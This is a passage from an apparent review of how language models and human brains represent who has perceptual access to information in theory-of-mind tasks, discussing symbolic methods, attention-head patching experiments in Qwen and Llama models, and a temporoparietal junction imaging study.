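The researchers wrote PDDL-MIND's rules for who sees and hears what, so the model doesn't have to infer what a character perceives from the fact that the character is present. If the benchmark's correct answers are based on the same rules, success shows mainly that the two sets of rules match. When GPT-4o had to write its own rules, its scores were 10 to 13 points below those of the full method.

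Yi and colleagues acknowledge that the gains may reflect a good match with their rules rather than better theory of mind. They also see this as useful for testing benchmarks, because a benchmark that a few fixed rules and a program can nearly solve mostly measures whether a model can keep track of events. This is a reasonable argument about what a benchmark tests, but it doesn't show that a model struggles with tracking locations rather than with working out who saw what, because the program does both.

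The rules would also give wrong answers in many ordinary situations. In Ullman's transparent-bag story, Sam can see the popcorn without opening the bag, but PDDL-MIND's rules record what is in a container only when someone opens it. The printed rules also add no "seen" entry for a bystander who watches someone else move an object, although the simulator that runs alongside them may add one. Without that entry, the record would be wrong in a true-belief task, where Sally watches the move, because it would treat her as having missed it.

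Sclar and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation of SymbolicToM, which assumes that everyone in a place witnesses what happens there. They point out that a person in the United States does not witness everything that happens in the country.

People also use knowledge that such rules leave out. Sclar and colleagues showed 20 people a ToMi story in which Oliver moves an object after Ethan has left the front yard for the kitchen. When Oliver moved a hat from a basket to a box, 80% agreed with the official answer that Ethan thought it was still in the basket. When he moved an apple to a pantry, only 20% agreed with the official answer, probably because pantries are usually in or near kitchens, where Ethan could have seen the apple arrive.

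### Methods that let the model judge access

Other methods let a language model judge who perceives what instead of using fixed rules. *Decompose-ToM*, which was partly inspired by the knowledge-access task, goes through a story and asks the model whether a character is aware of each statement. This could in principle handle a transparent bag, and researchers could score the awareness judgments separately from the final answer. But the model also keeps its own record of where things are, so its errors can still affect later steps.

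*EnigmaToM* (2025) also determines what a character could perceive in a separate step from the final answer. It uses a trained model to describe the state of each person and object, builds a map of who and what is where, and hides the events that a character could not have perceived. A wrong description can therefore lead it to hide the wrong events.

Two other methods are less useful for isolating access. *DEL-ToM* (2025) uses a formal logic of how events change beliefs to check a model's reasoning, so it tests the belief updates as well as the access they depend on. *Social World Models* (2025) has a model turn a story into a structured record of what people observe, do and think. If the record states what Sally thinks, a correct answer about her belief may only show that the model can read the record.

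## Whether language models have a separate mechanism for access

To learn how a model answers without outside help, researchers change one part of its computation at a time, using models whose internal workings they can inspect. If a model uses a separate step to judge whether a character had access to information, changing only that step should make the model answer as though the character had seen something they missed.

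### Attention heads and how to test them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. It updates these lists in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head computes a "query" for the token it is updating and a "key" for each earlier token, and it copies most from the tokens whose keys best match the query. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, give the weight that token t places on token s as proportional to

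exp(q_t · k_s / √d),

where q_t is the query, k_s is the key and d is their length. Heads can specialise. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey, describes heads in an older model that link verbs to their direct objects.

To find out what a head contributes, researchers run the model on one story and save the head's output. They then run it on a second story and substitute the saved output, leaving everything else alone. If the answer changes as predicted, the head probably carries the information that differs between the stories. Sahin and colleagues measure the change in logits, the scores a model gives to possible next words before it turns them into probabilities. A head's score is

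s = (ℓ*_new − ℓ*_old) − (ℓ_new − ℓ_old),

where ℓ_old is the logit of the second story's correct answer, ℓ_new is the logit of the answer the substitution should produce, and the star marks values after the substitution. If the model first favours "Elm Avenue" over "Juniper Lane" by 6 logits and then by only 2, the head scores 4.

Disturbing any part of a model might change its answer, so these experiments need controls. As one control, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) makes the same substitution in an equal number of randomly chosen heads.

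### One group of heads for mismatches and another for answers

Sahin and colleagues applied this method to Qwen2.5-14B, which has 1,920 heads. In one of their stories, Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives on, and Bob then moves the truck to Juniper Lane. In the matching story, she watches Bob move it before she drives on. The model's task is to predict where Alice would go to find the truck. Two other sets of stories are about dyed hair and a library book.

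The two truck stories differ both in whether Alice's belief is out of date and in the correct answer. To separate these differences, the researchers also used pairs of stories that differ in only one of these ways.

| What differs | First story | Second story | Predicted answer to the second story after substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether her belief is out of date | She misses the move from Elm to Juniper (answer: Elm) | She watches the move from Juniper to Elm (answer: Elm) | Juniper |
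| The answer | She misses the move from Elm to Juniper (answer: Elm) | She misses the move from Juniper to Elm (answer: Juniper) | Elm |
| Both | She misses the move from Elm to Juniper (answer: Elm) | She watches the move from Elm to Juniper (answer: Juniper) | Elm |

The first row is the most useful because Juniper is not the correct answer to either story. A head that only carried over the first story's answer could not produce Juniper.

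The heads that mattered most in the first comparison were mainly in layers 29 to 35, and those that mattered most in the second were in layers 36 to 46. Across all heads, scores from the two comparisons correlated at only 0.21. Sahin and colleagues conclude that the earlier group signals whether the belief differs from the current state of the world and the later group retrieves the answer.

When both things differed, each head's score was close to the sum of its scores in the other two comparisons (r = 0.98). Either set of scores alone predicted it less well (0.81 and 0.72). Gemma-2-27B, from a different model family, gave almost the same result. The addition is only approximate, since the best fit for Qwen weighted the answer scores by about 0.8 instead of 1. Still, the result is good evidence that the model handles these stories in two largely separate steps.

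### Photographs and Python lists

To find out whether the earlier group is specific to beliefs, the researchers wrote two matching tasks that don't involve beliefs. In one, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before or after Bob moves it, and the model has to identify where the truck is in the photograph. Bloom and German had pointed to a similar task that three-year-olds fail.

The other task uses Python code. The instruction `b = a.copy()` makes a separate list, which keeps its old values when `a` changes. The instruction `b = a` only gives the same list a second name, so any change to `a` also appears in `b`. The program then changes one element of `a`, and the model must give the corresponding element of `b`.

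The table shows how closely the heads' scores matched between tasks.

| Tasks compared | Mismatch scores | Answer scores |
|---|---|---|
| Belief and photograph | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Belief and code | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Photograph and code | 0.85 | 0.72 |

The same heads could still carry different information in each task. To check, Sahin and colleagues took 22 heads from the earlier group and calculated how their average output differed between out-of-date and up-to-date cases in one task. They then added this difference to the heads' outputs in another task. In the belief stories, the difference from photographs shifted the model towards the other answer by 23 logits, compared with 21 for the difference from beliefs and 16 for the difference from code. Shuffling the differences among the heads almost eliminated the effect. Transfer in other directions was weaker. On the photograph questions,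 for example, the difference from code had 23% of the effect of the difference from photographs.

These heads are not a mechanism for perceptual access in particular, because they also handle photographs and lists, which do not perceive anything. But the model could compute access in an earlier, more specialised step and pass the result to these heads. The experiment would probably miss such a step, because the researchers replaced outputs only at the last token of the prompt. The model might compute what Alice can see earlier, while processing the sentence in which she drives away.

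*Mechanist* (2026) identifies "belief heads" in Pythia-1B, a much smaller model, including one that helps it report what someone else believes. This is weak evidence of a mechanism specific to belief, since the heads in Qwen also looked like belief heads until researchers tested them on photographs and code.

Sahin and colleagues also tested how the mismatch signal affects the way the model retrieves answers. They edited the model's internal state just before most of the retrieval heads, adding the average difference in that state between false-belief and true-belief stories. The retrieval heads then attended more to the truck's old location, and subtracting the difference had the opposite effect. The model's answers changed less often. Adding the difference made the model name the old location in 31% of true-belief stories, while subtracting it made the model name the current location in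 only 5% of false-belief stories. The signal therefore influences where the model retrieves its answer from, but other parts of the model must also play a role.

### The missing story

A person can lack access to something without having an out-of-date belief about it. If Alice drives away and the truck does not move, she can no longer see it, but she is still right about where it is. The belief stories in the experiment do not include this case.

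| Story | Can Alice see the truck at the end? | Did she miss a move? | Is her belief out of date? | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She leaves, then the truck moves | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She watches the truck move, then leaves | No | No | No | Yes |
| She leaves, and the truck never moves | No | No | No | No |
| She leaves, and Bob moves the truck and brings it back | No | Yes | No | No |

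The two tested stories rule out a head that signals only that Alice cannot see the truck now, because she cannot see it at the end of either story and such a head would not distinguish between them. But a head that signals that she missed something would give the same results as one that signals that her belief is out of date.

The third story would allow a cleaner comparison with the first, because everything about Alice could stay the same while only the truck's movements varied. In the fourth, someone takes an object out of a box and puts it back, and many four-year-olds get this version wrong. If researchers insert the heads' output from this story into a true-belief story, it should push the model towards an out-of-date answer if the heads signal missed events, but not if they signal a mismatch with the world.

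A second experiment with Python comes close to this test. Sahin and colleagues asked about elements that were still the same in a copied list and its original. The heads' outputs depended on whether the question was about the copy, but not detectably on whether the element was out of date. It is as if the heads marked the copy as cut off from later changes, which is closer to lacking access than to being wrong. However, the original list had always changed somewhere, so the outputs may have reflected a difference between the lists as a whole. They were also related to the element's position in the prompt. A program that copies a list and then changes nothing would help settle the question.

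### What a model does when told who can observe whom

Prakash and colleagues studied characters who lack access but have no out-of-date beliefs. In their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. Some versions add "Bob can observe Carla's actions. Carla cannot observe Bob's actions." The model should then answer "coffee" when asked what Bob believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what Carla believes the bottle contains. Carla is in much the same position as Polly with the drawer.

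The researchers found that the models repeatedly used a procedure they call a lookback. The model creates two copies of an internal label, one beside a piece of information and one at a later token. An attention head can then match the copies and retrieve the information. To answer a question about Bob and the bottle, the model uses labels for "first character" and "first object" to find the right contents, then uses a second lookback to retrieve the word "beer".

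Another lookback handles the statement that one character can observe another. To locate it, the researchers used 80 pairs of stories that differed in whether the character in the question could observe the other character's actions. They copied the model's internal state from the story where the character could observe them into the story where the character could not, and checked whether the answer changed from "unknown" to the contents. The table gives the results for Llama-3-70B.

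| Part of the prompt that they replaced | Layers where this changed the answer |
|---|---|
| The sentences about who can observe whom | 10 to 23 |
| The question and what follows it | After 31 |
| Both | From 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, the answer changed only if the researchers replaced both parts. Prakash and colleagues explain that replacing one part leaves the two copies of the label mismatched, so the model cannot retrieve the information. They are less sure what the model retrieves, but their best guess is the label of the observed character, which the model then uses to find what that character did.

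Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B showed the same pattern. Llama-3-70B also showed it on stories from BigToM, in which someone who misses an event has a false belief, but for those stories the information occupied different parts of the model's internal state.

These results are the best evidence here that models represent access as something distinct. Changing only the information about who can observe whom is enough to change a model's answer from ignorance to belief. However, the model did not have to work out access for itself, because the story stated who could observe whom and the instructions said that people form beliefs only about what they do or observe. The experiment therefore shows how a model uses information about access, but not how it infers from a closed door or a departure that someone missed an event.

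It also does not show that the mechanism is specific to perception. Models also use lookbacks to connect Bob with his bottle, and Prakash and colleagues did not include a comparison like the one with photographs. Such a comparison could describe two printers and state whether one copies what the other prints. If the same internal signal controlled the model's answers about the printers, it would be a general signal for whether information gets from one place to another.

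The procedure also seems fragile. The researchers tested larger Llama and Qwen models on stories with three characters, three objects and three contents. The models did well when no character could observe another, but none reliably gave the right answers when some characters could observe others.

Both studies examined Qwen2.5-14B, so the two mechanisms may be parts of one process. Sahin and colleagues suggest that their mismatch signal determines whether the model uses the old or the current value, and that a lookback then retrieves that value. Nobody seems to have tested whether changing the information about who can observe whom also changes the mismatch signal.

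### Beliefs that do not depend on access

A story can also state a belief outright, so the model doesn't need to consider what anyone saw. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, compared stories like this with stories where the belief depends on what a character saw. In one story of the second kind, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna paint it but doesn't see Ben do so. The model then completes "Carol thinks the cup is". When the belief is stated, the text says "Anna believes the cup is blue."

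When the researchers changed which painter Carol saw, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer in 99% of cases. But when the text had stated the belief, adding a sentence about what someone saw almost never changed the answer. This part of the study looked only at answers, and any model that solves the first kind of story must take account of whom Carol saw. Steele and colleagues did not find out where in the model this happens.

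They did find that models represent stated beliefs and beliefs inferred from what someone saw in much the same part of their internal state. They identified a small part of that state that controls answers about stated beliefs, so that copying it from a "red" story into a "blue" one changes the answer to "red". In models without instruction training, copying this part had roughly three-quarters or more of its usual effect when the model had to infer the belief. The same was true when they identified the part using inferred beliefs and tested it on stated ones. In these models, then, access is part of one way of arriving at a belief, not part of attributing beliefs in general.

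A model can also judge access correctly and then fail to use that judgement. In *CARD* (2026), an agent operates a lever for a gate and may be too far away to see whether a traveller has gone through. When four vision-language models were asked what the agent *knew*, their answers depended on whether it could see the gate, but when they were asked what it *believed*, their answers depended on what had actually happened. This fits the gap that SimpleToM found between awareness and behaviour, and it suggests that models do not always use the same step to answer knowledge and belief questions.

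### Inferred visual knowledge in the human brain

Brain scans allow a rough comparison with people. The right temporoparietal junction, a region towards the back of the brain, becomes active when people read stories about what others think. Bio, Guterstam and colleagues tested whether its activity reflects what another person could have seen (*Right Temporoparietal Junction Encodes Inferred Visual Knowledge of Others*, 2022).

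Twenty-eight adults were scanned while they watched two cartoon heads facing two boxes. A ball appeared in one box, and a screen then blocked one head's view. The ball either switched boxes or stayed where it was. A question mark then appeared on one of the heads, and the participants had to say where that head would think the ball was. They were right 95% of the time. In some trials, a head's view was blocked but the ball didn't move, a case missing from the belief stories about Alice.

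The researchers trained a computer program to tell from brain activity whether the ball had switched boxes. When the head could see the boxes, the program was right 53% of the time using activity in the right temporoparietal junction, compared with 50% for guessing. When the head's view was blocked, the program did no better than guessing, even though the participants had seen the ball switch boxes. The difference between the two results was only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.04).

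Bio and colleagues conclude that the region represents what participants infer the head has seen. They found no sign that it represents whether the head's belief is true, although that signal might have been too weak to detect. If they are right, the region does almost the opposite of the earlier group of attention heads in Qwen, which signals a mismatch largely regardless of what the belief is about.

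However, a simpler explanation may be that the region responds to whether the participant has to use the ball's new location, whatever the participant thinks the head knows. The correct answer was the ball's second location only when the head had seen it switch, and in the other three cases it was the starting location. The researchers also found no significant difference in participants' overall brain activity between blocked and unblocked heads, and they did not report whether their program could distinguish the two from patterns of activity. Their result fits the idea that people use access to work out what someone knows, but the region may reflect the outcome of that step rather than the step itself.

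The contrast between people and models is also less clear than it may seem. According to Sahin and colleagues, the temporo-parietal junction responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, which suggests that people have a specialised mechanism for thinking about minds. But *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking*, a meta-analysis, notes that researchers have also linked the region to non-mental perspectives. Part of the area also responds when something unexpected draws a person's attention, but Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2009), in *Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind*, used high-resolution scans to show that this response comes from a neighbouring region.

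### How far the results reach

Most of the models in these studies have between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and the largest, Llama-3.1-405B, dates from 2024, so they are small or old compared with the leading models of late 2026. Outside researchers cannot repeat the experiments on the leading models because they would need to inspect and change the weights, which the companies do not release. The leading models also often reason in writing before they answer, so they may work out who saw what partly in that text, which a test of the last token of the prompt would miss.

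The lookback experiments also used only stories that the models answered correctly, so they do not show what goes wrong when a model fails. Researchers could investigate this with the three-character stories by inserting correct information about who observed whom at the layers where the model normally uses it. If the answers became correct, the model had probably failed to track that information. If they stayed wrong, the error more likely came from a later step.
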